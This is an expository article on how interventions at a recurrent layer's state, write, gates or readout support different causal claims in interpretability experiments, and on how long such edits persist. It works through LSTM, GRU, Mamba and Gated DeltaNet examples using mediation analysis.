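# Interventions on recurrent networks: how the place of the change affects the causal claim

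## Which parts of a recurrent network can be changed?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a fixed-size set of numbers, called its *state*, from each step to the next. The elements may be musical notes, samples of recorded speech or, in a language model, tokens (words and pieces of words). Whatever the network retains of the sequence has to fit in the state. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, instead stores information about every earlier token and uses all of it to process each new one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer does the same amount of computation for every token. This efficiency has brought recurrence back into language modelling. In *WriteSAE*, for example, Young (2026) experimented on Qwen3.5, a family of language models that includes recurrent layers of a type called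 Gated DeltaNet.

To learn how a recurrent network arrives at its output, researchers often change a number inside it, let the rest run on, and compare the results. A recurrent layer offers four natural places to do this: the state itself; the *write*, which is the new content that goes into the state at one step; a *gate*, which is a computed multiplier that sets how much the layer keeps, adds or lets out; and the *readout*, which the layer computes from its state and passes on. Experiments at these places answer different questions, and the equations show why.

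### The simple RNN and a common form

Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give the traditional recurrent network (RNN) as a single update, here with tanh as its squashing function:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, a list of numbers, and $h_t$ is the state, which starts at zero. The matrices $W$ and $U$ hold weights that the network learned in training and that stay the same at every step. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The network's prediction at step $t$ depends on $h_t$ alone.

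An experimenter can easily overwrite $h_t$, but this network has no gate to change, and it has no separate write because the unit replaces its whole content at every step. The effect of deleting $W x_t$ depends on what was already there, because tanh flattens large sums, so it is not equivalent to deleting a separate write. For example, an input term of 1 raises the state from 0 to 0.76 when $U h_{t-1}$ is 0, but only from 0.995 to 0.999 when $U h_{t-1}$ is 3.

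Later designs mostly share a form that pulls the pieces apart:

$$\text{new state} = \text{kept part} + \text{write}, \qquad \text{output} = \text{readout of the new state}$$

The new state is a sum of two terms, so an experimenter can remove one at that step without changing the other.

### The LSTM and the GRU

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997, has all four places in plain view. *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well on easier ones?* (2020) lists the standard equations:

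$$i_t = \sigma(W_i[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_i), \quad f_t = \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_f), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_o)$$

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_g)$$

$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $[h_{t-1},x_t]$ is the previous output joined to the current input. The $W$s and $b$s are learned weights. The cell $c_t$ is the state. The forget gate $f_t$ scales the old cell to give the kept part, and the input gate $i_t$ scales the candidate content $g_t$ to give the write. The output gate $o_t$ scales the readout, $h_t$.

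Many texts call $h_t$ the LSTM's "hidden state", but the long-term store is $c_t$. The layer sends $h_t$ up to the next layer as its output and forward to step $t+1$, where it helps to compute all three gates and the candidate. Overwriting $h_t$ therefore changes both the layer's current output and what the layer keeps and writes at the next step. An experimenter who wants to change only the current output has to change the copy that goes up and leave the copy that goes forward alone.

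Chung and colleagues use a variant of the LSTM in which the gates also take the cell's contents as an input, through extra weights. In that variant, changing the cell affects the next forget and input gates directly, whereas in the standard LSTM it affects them only through the hidden state $h$. Changing the cell is therefore a slightly different experiment in each network, although both are called LSTMs.

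The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is more compact. In Chung and colleagues' notation:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t\odot h_{t-1})), \qquad h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t\odot\tilde h_t$$

The GRU has no separate cell and no output gate, so $h_t$ is both the state and the readout. The update gate $z_t$ controls both how much old content the unit keeps and how much new content it writes, so raising $z_t$ by some amount lowers the share of old content by the same amount. A GRU therefore cannot keep everything and write a great deal in the same step, as an LSTM can. The reset gate $r_t$ acts earlier, controlling how much of the old state enters the candidate $\tilde h_t$, and so affects what the unit writes.

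The role of the update gate $z_t$ depends on convention. In the 2020 paper on subject-verb agreement, $z_t$ multiplies the old state and $1-z_t$ multiplies the candidate. Setting $z_t$ to zero therefore overwrites the memory, whereas it would freeze the memory under the opposite convention.

### Mamba

A state-space model (SSM) is a recurrent layer whose update is linear in the state, with no tanh between one state and the next. Older SSMs used fixed coefficients for this update. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made the coefficients depend on the input, so the layer can treat a useful token and a filler word differently.

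A Mamba layer runs many small recurrences in parallel, one per channel. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, write out the recurrence for channel $e$, whose state $h_{t,e}$ is a short list of numbers:

$$h_{t,e} = \bar A_{t,e}\odot h_{t-1,e} + \bar B_{t,e}\,x_{t,e}, \qquad y_{t,e} = C_t h_{t,e} + D x_{t,e}$$

$$\bar A_{t,e} = \exp(-\Delta_{t,e}\,a_e), \quad \bar B_{t,e} = \Delta_{t,e}B_t, \quad \Delta_{t,e} = \log\!\left(1+e^{\,w_e\cdot x_t + b_e}\right)$$

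Here $x_t$ is the layer's preprocessed input and $x_{t,e}$ is its entry for this channel. The vector $a_e$ holds learned, positive decay rates (shorthand for a slightly longer expression in the original). $B_t$ and $C_t$ are linear functions of $x_t$, while $w_e$, $b_e$ and $D$ are learned weights. The kept part is $\bar A_{t,e}\odot h_{t-1,e}$, the write is $\bar B_{t,e}x_{t,e}$, and $C_t$ reads out the state. The term $Dx_{t,e}$ bypasses the state, so $y_t$ is not purely a readout of the state.

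The step size $\Delta$ acts as a gate. With a decay rate of 1 and $\Delta = 0.1$, the layer keeps about 90% of the old state and scales the incoming content by 0.1. With $\Delta = 3$, it keeps about 5% and scales the incoming content by 3. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, where each channel's state is a single number, the recurrence becomes $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$ with $g_t = \sigma(\text{Linear}(x_t))$, which has the same form as the GRU's update. Changing $\Delta$ therefore changes both how much of the old state the layer keeps and how strongly it writes new content. To change only one of these, an experimenter has to intervene later, at $\bar A$ or at $\bar B$.

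The recurrence sits in the middle of a longer sequence of operations. The layer takes its input from the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer in the network adds its output, and projects it into two branches. The main branch passes through a short convolution, which blends each channel with its values at the three preceding tokens, then through a nonlinear function called SiLU, $\text{silu}(u) = u\,\sigma(u)$, and then through the recurrence. The layer multiplies the recurrence's output by the SiLU of the other branch, the skip gate, projects the product and adds it to the residual stream. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the successor model Mamba-2 in the same order and calls the convolution's contribution a local memory. Wiping $h_t$ in an experiment does not remove every trace of the recent past, because the convolution can still bring the last three tokens into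 the next write.

The skip gate is another trap in the names. It multiplies what comes out of the recurrence, and neither the kept part nor the write depends on it. Gu and Dao separate the older sense of gating, which controls what enters a memory that runs through time, from the looser modern sense of any multiplication between two branches. Their results on selective copying, a task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among fillers, show how much the difference counts:

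- A fixed-coefficient SSM with no multiplicative gate scored 18.3%.
- The same SSM inside the Mamba block, skip gate included, scored 56.4%.
- An SSM with input-dependent coefficients and no multiplicative gate scored 97.0%, and the full Mamba layer 99.8%.

The skip gate helps somewhat when the memory is weak, but it cannot replace control over the memory itself. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) compares the skip gate to the LSTM and GRU gates that control state updates. This comparison is misleading because the skip gate most resembles the LSTM's output gate, and only loosely, since the LSTM's gated output returns to the same layer at the next step and Mamba's does not. In the paper's notation, $h$ is the residual stream and $s$ is the output of the recurrence, so neither symbol refers to the recurrent state.

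### The gated delta rule

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, proposed a layer whose state is a matrix $S_t$ that works as a lookup table:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

For each token, the network computes a key vector $k_t$, a value vector $v_t$ and a query vector $q_t$, each through a linear projection, a short convolution and a SiLU. The matrix $v_t k_t^\top$ stores the value under the key. Since keys have length one, multiplying this matrix by $k_t$ gives back $v_t$. $I$ is the identity matrix. The decay $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, scales down the whole state matrix, and the writing strength $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the network writes to the entry under the current key.

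Looking up $k_t$ straight after the update shows the rule at work:

$$S_t k_t = \alpha_t(1-\beta_t)\,S_{t-1}k_t + \beta_t v_t$$

The new value completely replaces the old one when $\beta_t = 1$, while at $\beta_t = 0$ the old value stays and only fades by the factor $\alpha_t$. If we drop the erasing factor and fix the writing strength at 1, we get $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, which is essentially Mamba-2.

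So $\beta_t$ has two jobs, erasing and writing, and a change to it alters both. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, treat this tie as a flaw in the design and give each job its own gate. (They and Young also write the state the other way round, as the transpose of $S_t$.)

There is some room for dispute over what counts as the write. Rearranging the rule gives

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

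and Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the entire second term, the new value minus the value already on file, as what the layer writes. Young takes only $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$. Deleting the larger term leaves the old entry in place, while deleting Young's term still lets the erasing go ahead, so the entry shrinks and nothing replaces it. Young's definition has the advantage that the write does not contain the old state, and the erasing then belongs to the kept part. The table follows it.

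| Layer | State | Kept part | Write | Gates | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | $h_t$ | not separate | not separate | none | $h_t$ itself |
| LSTM | $c_t$ | $f_t\odot c_{t-1}$ | $i_t\odot g_t$ | $f_t$ keeps, $i_t$ writes, $o_t$ lets out | $h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$ |
| GRU | $h_t$ | $(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}$ | $z_t\odot\tilde h_t$ | $z_t$ keeps and writes, $r_t$ shapes the candidate | $h_t$ itself |
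| Mamba | $h_t$ | $\bar A_t\odot h_{t-1}$ | $\bar B_t x_t$ | $\Delta_t$ keeps and writes, skip gate acts on output only | $C_t h_t$, then $Dx_t$ and the skip gate |
| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t$ | $\alpha_t S_{t-1}(I-\beta_t k_tk_t^\top)$ | $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$ | $\alpha_t$ keeps, $\beta_t$ erases and writes, output gate acts on output only | $S_t q_t$, then normalization and the output gate |

### The network unrolled in time

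Unrolling a recurrent layer in time turns its diagram from a loop, in which the layer appears to cause itself, into a causal graph. Every quantity gets a separate copy for each step, and an arrow runs from each copy to whatever directly depends on it. Arrows run from earlier steps to later ones and, within a step, from input to output, so no path returns to its start.

In the graph of a standard LSTM layer, $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ have arrows to the three gates and the candidate. The forget gate, the input gate, the candidate and the previous cell state $c_{t-1}$ have arrows to $c_t$, and $c_t$ and the output gate have arrows to $h_t$. Two routes lead to the next time step, one from $c_t$ to $c_{t+1}$ and the other from $h_t$ to the next step's gates and candidate. A GRU carries forward only one state, $h_t$, which has arrows to the next state and to the next step's gates and candidate.

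The graph of a Mamba or Gated DeltaNet layer has no arrow from the state or readout at step $t$ to the same layer's gates at step $t+1$. Yang and colleagues note that modern forget gates depend only on the input and no longer on the previous hidden state, which lets the hardware process many steps in parallel. Within the layer, only the state itself and the short convolution carry information forward. Changing the layer's readout at step $t$ therefore cannot alter that layer's own later states while the input text stays fixed. The change can still affect other layers, because the readout enters the layer above, which may write it into its own state. How long any of these effects lasts depends on the gates at later steps.

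### Interventions, ablations and patches

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a (hard) intervention on a causal model as replacing the rule that computes each chosen variable with a constant, while leaving every other rule unchanged. In the unrolled graph, the arrows into the chosen variable no longer have any effect, and the arrows out of it carry the new value. An ordinary intervention changes one copy of a quantity at one step, whereas *clamping* fixes the quantity at every step. Editing a weight is different again, because the network uses the same weight at every step.

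An *ablation* is an intervention meant to remove a component's contribution. Experimenters have to replace the component with something, and they usually choose one of three replacements.

**Zero ablation** replaces a value with zero, and what this removes depends heavily on where it is done. Zeroing the state returns it to the blank state with which the network began, while zeroing a write means that the token adds nothing. The effect of zeroing a gate depends on the gate. A zero forget gate in an LSTM erases the memory, as does a zero $\alpha_t$ in Gated DeltaNet, but a zero $\Delta_t$ in Mamba leaves the memory unchanged and blocks the write.

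**Mean ablation** replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. This keeps what the component always contributes and removes what varies between inputs.

**Resample ablation** replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso prefer it for many of their experiments because substituting zeros or averages can put a network in conditions that never occur in normal use, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works.

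Geiger and colleagues add that ablation in general can show whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

*Patching*, or an interchange intervention, is the same operation as resample ablation with a more deliberate choice of the other input. Sharma and colleagues run the model three times. The clean run uses a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", to which the right answer is basketball. The corrupted run swaps in Pelé, and the model's answer changes to soccer. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but with one internal value copied over from the clean run. If $p$ is the probability of "basketball" in each run, the score of the patch is its normalized indirect effect:

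$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the patched run. The score is 0.35/0.7 = 0.5, which means that copying a single value restored half of the lost probability. The score is 0 if the patch leaves the probability unchanged and 1 if it restores all of the loss. It can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

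Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patch in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, on a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. Instead of a probability, they use the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names, scaled so that 0 means clean behaviour and 1 means corrupted behaviour. In both papers, a score of 1 means that the output matched the run the patch came from. But copying a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether that value is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the model can still answer without the original. If a network has two redundant routes to the answer, restoring one might be enough to recover the answer, and corrupting one might leave it unchanged, so high importance on one scale does not guarantee high importance on the other.

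Software affects which of these experiments people run. Mamba's fast implementation computes the states in the processor's on-chip memory and returns only the outputs, so a researcher who wants to set $h_t$ needs code that exposes it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used a library with access points at the layer's input, the convolution, the input to the recurrence, the state at a given token, the skip branch and the final projection. Without such access, the readout is much easier to reach than the state.

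### What "this component matters" can mean

At step 5, an example LSTM with a single unit has a previous cell state of 1.0, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5, a candidate value of 0.8 and an output gate of 0.5. The table shows the result of setting one quantity to zero at that step.

| Set to zero at step 5 | Cell $c_5$ | Output $h_5$ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.30 | 0.43 |
| the state $c_5$ | 0 | 0 |
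| the write $i_5 g_5$ | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| the forget gate $f_5$ | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| the readout $h_5$ | 1.30 | 0 |

Zeroing the state erases the network's memory, while zeroing the readout leaves it intact. Both give the same output at step 5, so that output alone cannot distinguish the two interventions.

Suppose the network's answer at step 20 goes wrong after one of these changes. If the experimenter zeroed the state, the answer depended on something the unit had accumulated by step 5, from that token or earlier ones. If the experimenter zeroed the write, the failure points to what that one token added, given what was already stored. If the change was to the forget gate, the answer depended on the unit keeping its old content at that step, but the result doesn't show what that content was. If the change was to the readout, the answer depended on what the unit sent out at step 5, to the layer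 above or to its own gates at the next step. A paper could report any of these results as "this component matters", so a reader has to check which of the four claims the experiment supports.

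## How long does the effect of a change last?

An edit at step 5 can make an answer at step 20 wrong only if something carries its effect across the steps between. In a layer whose update is linear in the state, a short formula gives the size of the effect at step 20. An LSTM has no equally simple formula, because the change also alters its later gates.

### The propagation rule

Take a layer whose state is a single number:

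$$h_t = f_t h_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the forget gate, $w_t$ is the write and $C_t$ is the weight that turns the state into the output. Suppose the layer runs twice on the same input, and in the second run an experimenter adds $d$ to the state at step $t$. One step later, the first run has the state $f_{t+1}h_t + w_{t+1}$ and the second has $f_{t+1}(h_t + d) + w_{t+1}$. The write is the same in both, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves a difference of $f_{t+1}d$. Each further step multiplies the difference by one more gate, and the readout converts it into a change in the output:

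$$\Delta y_{t+k} = C_{t+k}\,(f_{t+k}\cdots f_{t+2}\,f_{t+1})\,d$$

With $k=0$ this is the *local effect*, $C_t d$. The effect at all later steps is the *propagated effect*. The rule is exact for changes of any size, as long as the later gates, writes and readout weights are the same in both runs.

*Structured Memory for Edge Language Models* (2026) gives each token's contribution to the final state as its write multiplied by all the later gates. An artificial change is multiplied by the same gates, so it fades exactly as fast as real content stored in the same place.

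If the gate has a constant value $f$, the change halves every $\ln 0.5/\ln f$ steps. That is about 6.6 steps at a gate of 0.9 and about 69 at 0.99, so a small difference between gates can make a tenfold difference to memory. Published figures need care because researchers use different thresholds. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) uses "half-life" for the time until the product falls to $1/e$, or about 37%, while *Structured Memory for Edge Language Models* counts the steps until it falls below 0.001. At a gate of 0.9, the product falls to one half after 6.6 steps, to $1/e$ after 9.5 and below 0.001 after 66.

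The memory of the single-layer model consists of several heads, which are parallel recurrences with their own gates, and their decay times vary widely. Six heads reach the $1/e$ mark within 1 to 3 tokens, and nine others take between 5 and 322. The effect of the same edit could therefore last only a few tokens in one head and hundreds in another.

Trained gates also vary with the text. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, write the gate in Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet layers as $\exp(-\lambda\delta_t)$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed rate for each head and $\delta_t$ is a step size that depends on the current token. They compare $\delta_t$ to a clock. The half-life of a change is constant in clock time, but the number of tokens it spans depends on the text. For example, after 100 tokens with a gate of 0.99, 37% of a change remains, and a single token with a gate of 0.01 then removes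 99% of that remainder.

Gated DeltaNet has a further complication, since it erases as well as decays. Young subtracts the original run from the edited one, which again cancels the later writes. In the notation where $S_t$ multiplies the key from the left, the difference $\delta S$ follows

$$\delta S_{t+1} = \alpha_{t+1}\,\delta S_t\,(I-\beta_{t+1}k_{t+1}k_{t+1}^\top)$$

The part of the change stored under the new token's key shrinks by an extra factor of $1-\beta_{t+1}$, and the rest shrinks only by $\alpha_{t+1}$. With $\beta_{t+1}=1$, a later token with the same key deletes the change at once, while a token with an orthogonal key only lets it decay. The product of the gates is therefore an upper limit on what survives. Young uses it to predict changes in the model's word scores. Qwen3.5 also rescales each head's readout to a standard size, as Mia and Amini point out. An edit that halves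 a head's whole state would thus leave its normalized output almost unchanged.

A change can also be invisible at first and appear later, because $C_t$ differs from token to token. In *Rethinking Mamba-3 Integration Rules*, Chang, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found heads that work this way in Mamba-3, a successor to Mamba-2 in which each write mixes content from the current token and the previous one. In small models that they trained with equal weights on the two tokens, some early heads learned to make $B_t$, the direction in which the current token's content is written to the state, nearly orthogonal to $C_t$, the direction in which the state is read. The current token's content therefore barely reaches the output at its own step, but it can still reach the output at later tokens, where $C$ is different. For such a head, a local effect near zero would not be evidence that the content is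 unimportant.

### Four edits to the same step

Suppose the forget gate is always 0.9, the readout weight is 1, and the writes at four successive steps are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. The states are then 1, 0.9, 1.31 and 1.179, and the outputs are the same. The state at step 3 is the sum of the kept part, 0.81, and the write, 0.5.

| Set to zero at step 3 | Change in the state at step 3 | Change in the output at step 3 | Change in the output at step 4 |
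|---|---|---|---|
| the readout | 0 | −1.31 | 0 |
| the write | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| the forget gate | −0.81 | −0.81 | −0.729 |
| the state | −1.31 | −1.31 | −1.179 |

The readout and state edits again have indistinguishable effects at first, but at step 4 the output has fully recovered from the readout edit, while 90% of the state edit's effect remains.

At both steps, the state effect is the sum of the write and gate effects: 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31 and 0.45 + 0.729 = 1.179. This is because the state at step 3 is the kept part plus the write. Zeroing the forget gate removes the kept part, and zeroing the write removes the rest. The later steps are linear, so they preserve the sum.

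Even in this layer, the effects of edits at different steps may not add up. Zeroing the write at step 1 lowers the state at step 3 by 0.81, and so does zeroing the forget gate at step 3. Doing both also lowers it by 0.81, because the first edit has already removed the content that the second would delete. Adding the effects of the separate ablations would count that content twice.

### Gates that react to the change

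The propagation rule fails in a standard LSTM because $h_t$ feeds into the next step's gates and candidate, so the later gates and writes differ between the two runs.

A small alteration to the example shows the consequences. Let the forget gate at step 4 depend on the output at step 3, as $f_4 = \sigma(0.887 + y_3)$. With the original output of 1.31, the gate is still 0.9, so the unedited run is the same as before. The edits now give different results at step 4:

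| Set to zero at step 3 | Forget gate at step 4 | Output at step 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.900 | 1.179 | 0 |
| the readout | 0.708 | 0.928 | −0.251 |
| the write | 0.845 | 0.685 | −0.494 |
| the forget gate | 0.800 | 0.400 | −0.779 |
| the state | 0.708 | 0 | −1.179 |

The write and gate effects now add up to −1.273, which is larger than the state effect. The readout edit now also has a propagated effect, although it did not change the stored number at step 3. A real LSTM has more of these routes, since $h_t$ enters all three gates and the candidate. Editing an output gate once can therefore change what the LSTM writes and forgets from the next step on. Because of the tanh in a real LSTM's readout, the effects already fail to add up at step 3.

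A change can have a large effect through $h$. *h-detach* (2018) splits the LSTM's gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change, into a part that travels through the cell and a part that travels through $h$. During training, the part through $h$ can be much larger than the part through the cell, so the method blocks it at random steps.

An LSTM's decay does not follow from its forget gates alone, so researchers have to measure it. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) gave an LSTM language model the second part of a long sentence from *Anna Karenina*, preceded either by the true first part or by a random passage from the novel. They measured how quickly each unit's activity in the two cases converged. The difference halved in under three words for about 70% of the 635 units, and took more than seven words to halve for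 about 13%. These figures include the effects of the gates reacting to the change, because the changed context altered both the cell and $h$. They also depend on the text, since most units kept little trace of the earlier passage when it ended with a full stop.

Mamba is simpler because $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ all come from the layer's own input at the current token, as Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) stress in *Beyond State Capacity*. If the text stays fixed, editing the state therefore doesn't change the layer's later gates, and the propagation rule holds exactly within the layer.

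This does not hold for the whole network, because the edited layer sends a different output to the layers above, which compute their gates from it. The same happens with an edit to every layer, as Mia and Amini note of their own experiment. Only the first recurrent layer then receives the same input as before, and only if the text is the same. When a model generates its own text, a changed output can lead to a different next word, which changes the input to every layer, including the first.

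### Direct and indirect effects over time

In the altered example, zeroing the write affects step 4 by two routes. It makes the state smaller, and the forget gate changes in response. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines ways to separate such routes. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease.

The *total effect* of the drug compares recovery with and without it and lets aspirin use follow. The *natural direct effect* compares the same two treatments but holds each patient's aspirin at the amount they would take without the drug. The *natural indirect effect* withholds the drug and gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. In the network, the edit corresponds to the drug, the later gate to the aspirin and the later output to recovery. Each effect then takes one extra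 run, which the experimenter compares with the original:

| Run | Forget gate at step 4 | Change in the output at step 4 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| edited | free to react (0.845) | −0.494 | total |
| edited | held at its original value (0.9) | −0.450 | direct |
| original | copied from the edited run (0.845) | −0.072 | indirect |

The propagation rule predicts the direct effect. The direct and indirect effects sum to −0.522, which is larger in magnitude than the total effect of −0.494. Pearl proves that the two effects sum to the total in linear models, but the product of a gate and a state is not linear when both change. In general, the total equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of reversing the change. Here, returning the gate to 0.9 in the edited run raises the output by 0.044, so the total is −0.450 − 0.044 = −0.494. The gate therefore accounts for 0.044 of the drop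 in output if the experimenter changes it after the state, or 0.072 if the experimenter changes it before.

The direct and indirect effects can even both be 0 when the total effect is not. Suppose the original state and the next forget gate are both 0, and an edit that sets the state to 1 also opens the gate fully. The total effect one step later is 1. But holding the gate shut gives a direct effect of 0, and opening it on the original state gives an indirect effect of 0, because the state and the gate have to change together to produce the effect. A researcher who froze the gates and saw no effect could easily conclude that the state did not matter.

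The write effect also depends on the value at which the researcher freezes the gate. Holding the gate at 0.5 in both runs makes the effect −0.25 instead of −0.45. Pearl calls the effect measured at a value the experimenter chooses the *controlled direct effect*. Freezing gates at zero or at their average over many texts measures this kind of effect. Measuring the natural direct effect requires the gate values from the original run.

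Medical researchers can rarely measure natural effects without further assumptions, because they would have to test the same patient twice from the same starting point. Researchers who study networks can repeat a run exactly, which removes most of the difficulty. They still have to decide which routes to count, and there are a great many routes over many steps.

*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) extends Pearl's method to treatments that recur over time. In its example, doctors give HIV patients a drug every month, and Shpitser wants to find the part of the drug's effect that runs through whether patients keep taking it. The calculation treats the drug as present along the chosen routes and absent along all others. The effect along the other routes is the total effect minus the effect along the chosen ones. For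 a zeroed write, choosing the route through the state gives an effect of −0.450 along that route and leaves −0.044 for the gate.

The effects along the two kinds of route are hard to separate when one variable lies on both. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes this condition, called the *recanting witness*, which Avin, Shpitser and Pearl identified in 2005. Suppose a researcher edits an LSTM's cell at step 3 and wants only the effect that passes from cell to cell. The cell at step 4 belongs to that route, but it also affects the gates at step 5 through $h_4$. The researcher would have to use its edited value for the next cell and its original value for the next gates. A patient cannot have two values of the same variable at once, so data on patients generally cannot separate the routes. In a network, the researcher can separate them by recording every gate and candidate in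 the original run and imposing them on the edited run from step 4 onwards, while letting the edit carry forward through the cells.

Subtracting that direct effect from the total leaves the effect of all routes that pass through a gate or candidate at any point. Mittinty and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models*, define the mediated effect more narrowly. In their study of family circumstances and child mental health, the mediator is the mother's distress over several years. They count a route as mediated only if the exposure affects distress directly, and not if it first changes something else that later causes distress. Counting every route through the mediator would require assumptions too strong for observed data. Under their rule, a route from the edited cell to a later cell and then to a gate would count toward the cell's share. Either convention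 works for a network, but the two can assign very different shares to the gates, so researchers have to state which one they use.

Freezing later states and freezing gates test different things. Suppose a researcher edits the state of one Mamba layer at step $t$, then holds that layer's states at their original values from step $t+1$ on, so that its memory can't carry the change forward. Any effect on later tokens must then have left the layer through its readout at step $t$ and passed through the states or short convolutions of the layers above. Freezing the gates in those layers too would show how much of the effect depended on the gates changing in response to the edit.

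Yarden and colleagues measured an effect that passes through gates, in this case the step sizes $\Delta$ of Mamba-2 models. The models read a name and then had to find its phone number in a long list. Accuracy was much higher when an extra word in the prompt marked the right entry. The researchers then ran the unmarked prompt but copied in the step sizes that the phone number's ten tokens had in the marked run, in every layer. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompt. In Pearl's terms, the marker's indirect effect through the step sizes was nearly as large as its total effect. Copying the unmarked step sizes into the marked run lowered accuracy to the unmarked level, so the marker had almost no direct effect. Because $\Delta$ controls both keeping and writing, the experiment does not separate their contributions.

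### One edit or a clamp

All the edits so far changed a quantity at one step. Clamping it can give quite different results. In the original example, with its constant gate of 0.9, clamping each quantity to zero from step 3 onwards gives these changes:

| Clamped to zero from step 3 | Change in the output at step 3 | Change in the output at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| the readout | −1.31 | −1.179 |
| the write | −0.5 | −0.45 |
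| the forget gate | −0.81 | −1.179 |
| the state | −1.31 | −1.179 |

Clamping the readout now gives the same output as clamping the state, even though the memory is intact in the first case and empty in the second. The difference appears only when the experimenter releases the clamp. At step 5 the output recovers completely from the readout clamp, but after the state clamp it lacks the 1.061 that the layer would still have held. Clamping the forget gate also has the same effect as clamping the state at step 4, because the clamp then deletes the write that survived step 3. A study that reports only clamped ablations therefore loses much of the information that distinguishes the four places.

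Small changes can also build up under a clamp. Adding 0.1 to the write once changes the state by at most 0.1, but adding it at every step eventually raises the state by $0.1/(1-f)$, which is 1 at a gate of 0.9 and 10 at a gate of 0.99. Changes to the gate compound too. Lowering a gate from 0.99 to 0.9801 for one step leaves 1% less of the older content. Making the same change at all 69 steps of a half-life reduces the surviving share from a half to a quarter.

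Mia and Amini's experiment makes this second kind of change. They doubled the forgetting rate of every recurrent head in Qwen3.5. This squares every gate and, for fixed inputs and a constant gate, halves the half-life of what the gate retains. Three models wrote 11.7–18.6% fewer tokens of reasoning on a held-out set of mathematics problems. Because every head forgot faster throughout each solution, the result does not show what any single gate does at any single token.

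Mia and Amini changed the rule that computes the gates instead of clamping them. *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan, 2026) builds interventions from settings at single numbered steps, so a clamp over a finite text is a list of such settings. The paper also proposes *structure interventions*, which rewrite the rule that computes a variable from some step onwards. A clamped gate no longer depends on the text, while Mia and Amini's gates still rise and fall with each token, but from a lower level. Clamping tests whether the network depends on that variation at all, and changing the rule tests how much it depends on the overall rate.

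A sustained edit does not always have a larger later effect than a single one. In Mamba-3, each write to the state combines the current token's content, weighted by a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, with the previous token's content, weighted by $1-\lambda$. Each token's content therefore enters the state twice, at its own step and at the next. Raising $\lambda$ at one step gives the current token more weight and the previous token less, which can change every later output. But if the step sizes are equal and $\lambda$ rises by the same amount at every step, each token gains as much weight at its own step as it loses at the next. Its weight in later outputs therefore stays the same, and only the current token's contribution to each output changes.

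Chang and colleagues measured both parts in released models by resetting $\lambda$ to 1/2 at every token. In one early layer of a 443-million-parameter model, the reset lowered the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 18.8 percentage points. Applying only the change in the current token's contribution lowered it by 18.9 points, and applying only the change in past tokens' contributions lowered it by 0.3. But applying the past-token change in all layers at once lowered the score by 13 to 15 points across the four models they tested. A propagated effect that is negligible in one layer can therefore become large when the same edit is made in every layer.

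## What does changing the readout show?

Replacing a layer's readout at one token tests whether the rest of the network uses what the layer sends out at that token, not whether the layer has the information. If the answer stays the same, the layer's state may contain nothing relevant, or it may hold something that the network only uses twenty tokens later. The layer may also have sent the information out, but the network could get it from somewhere else.

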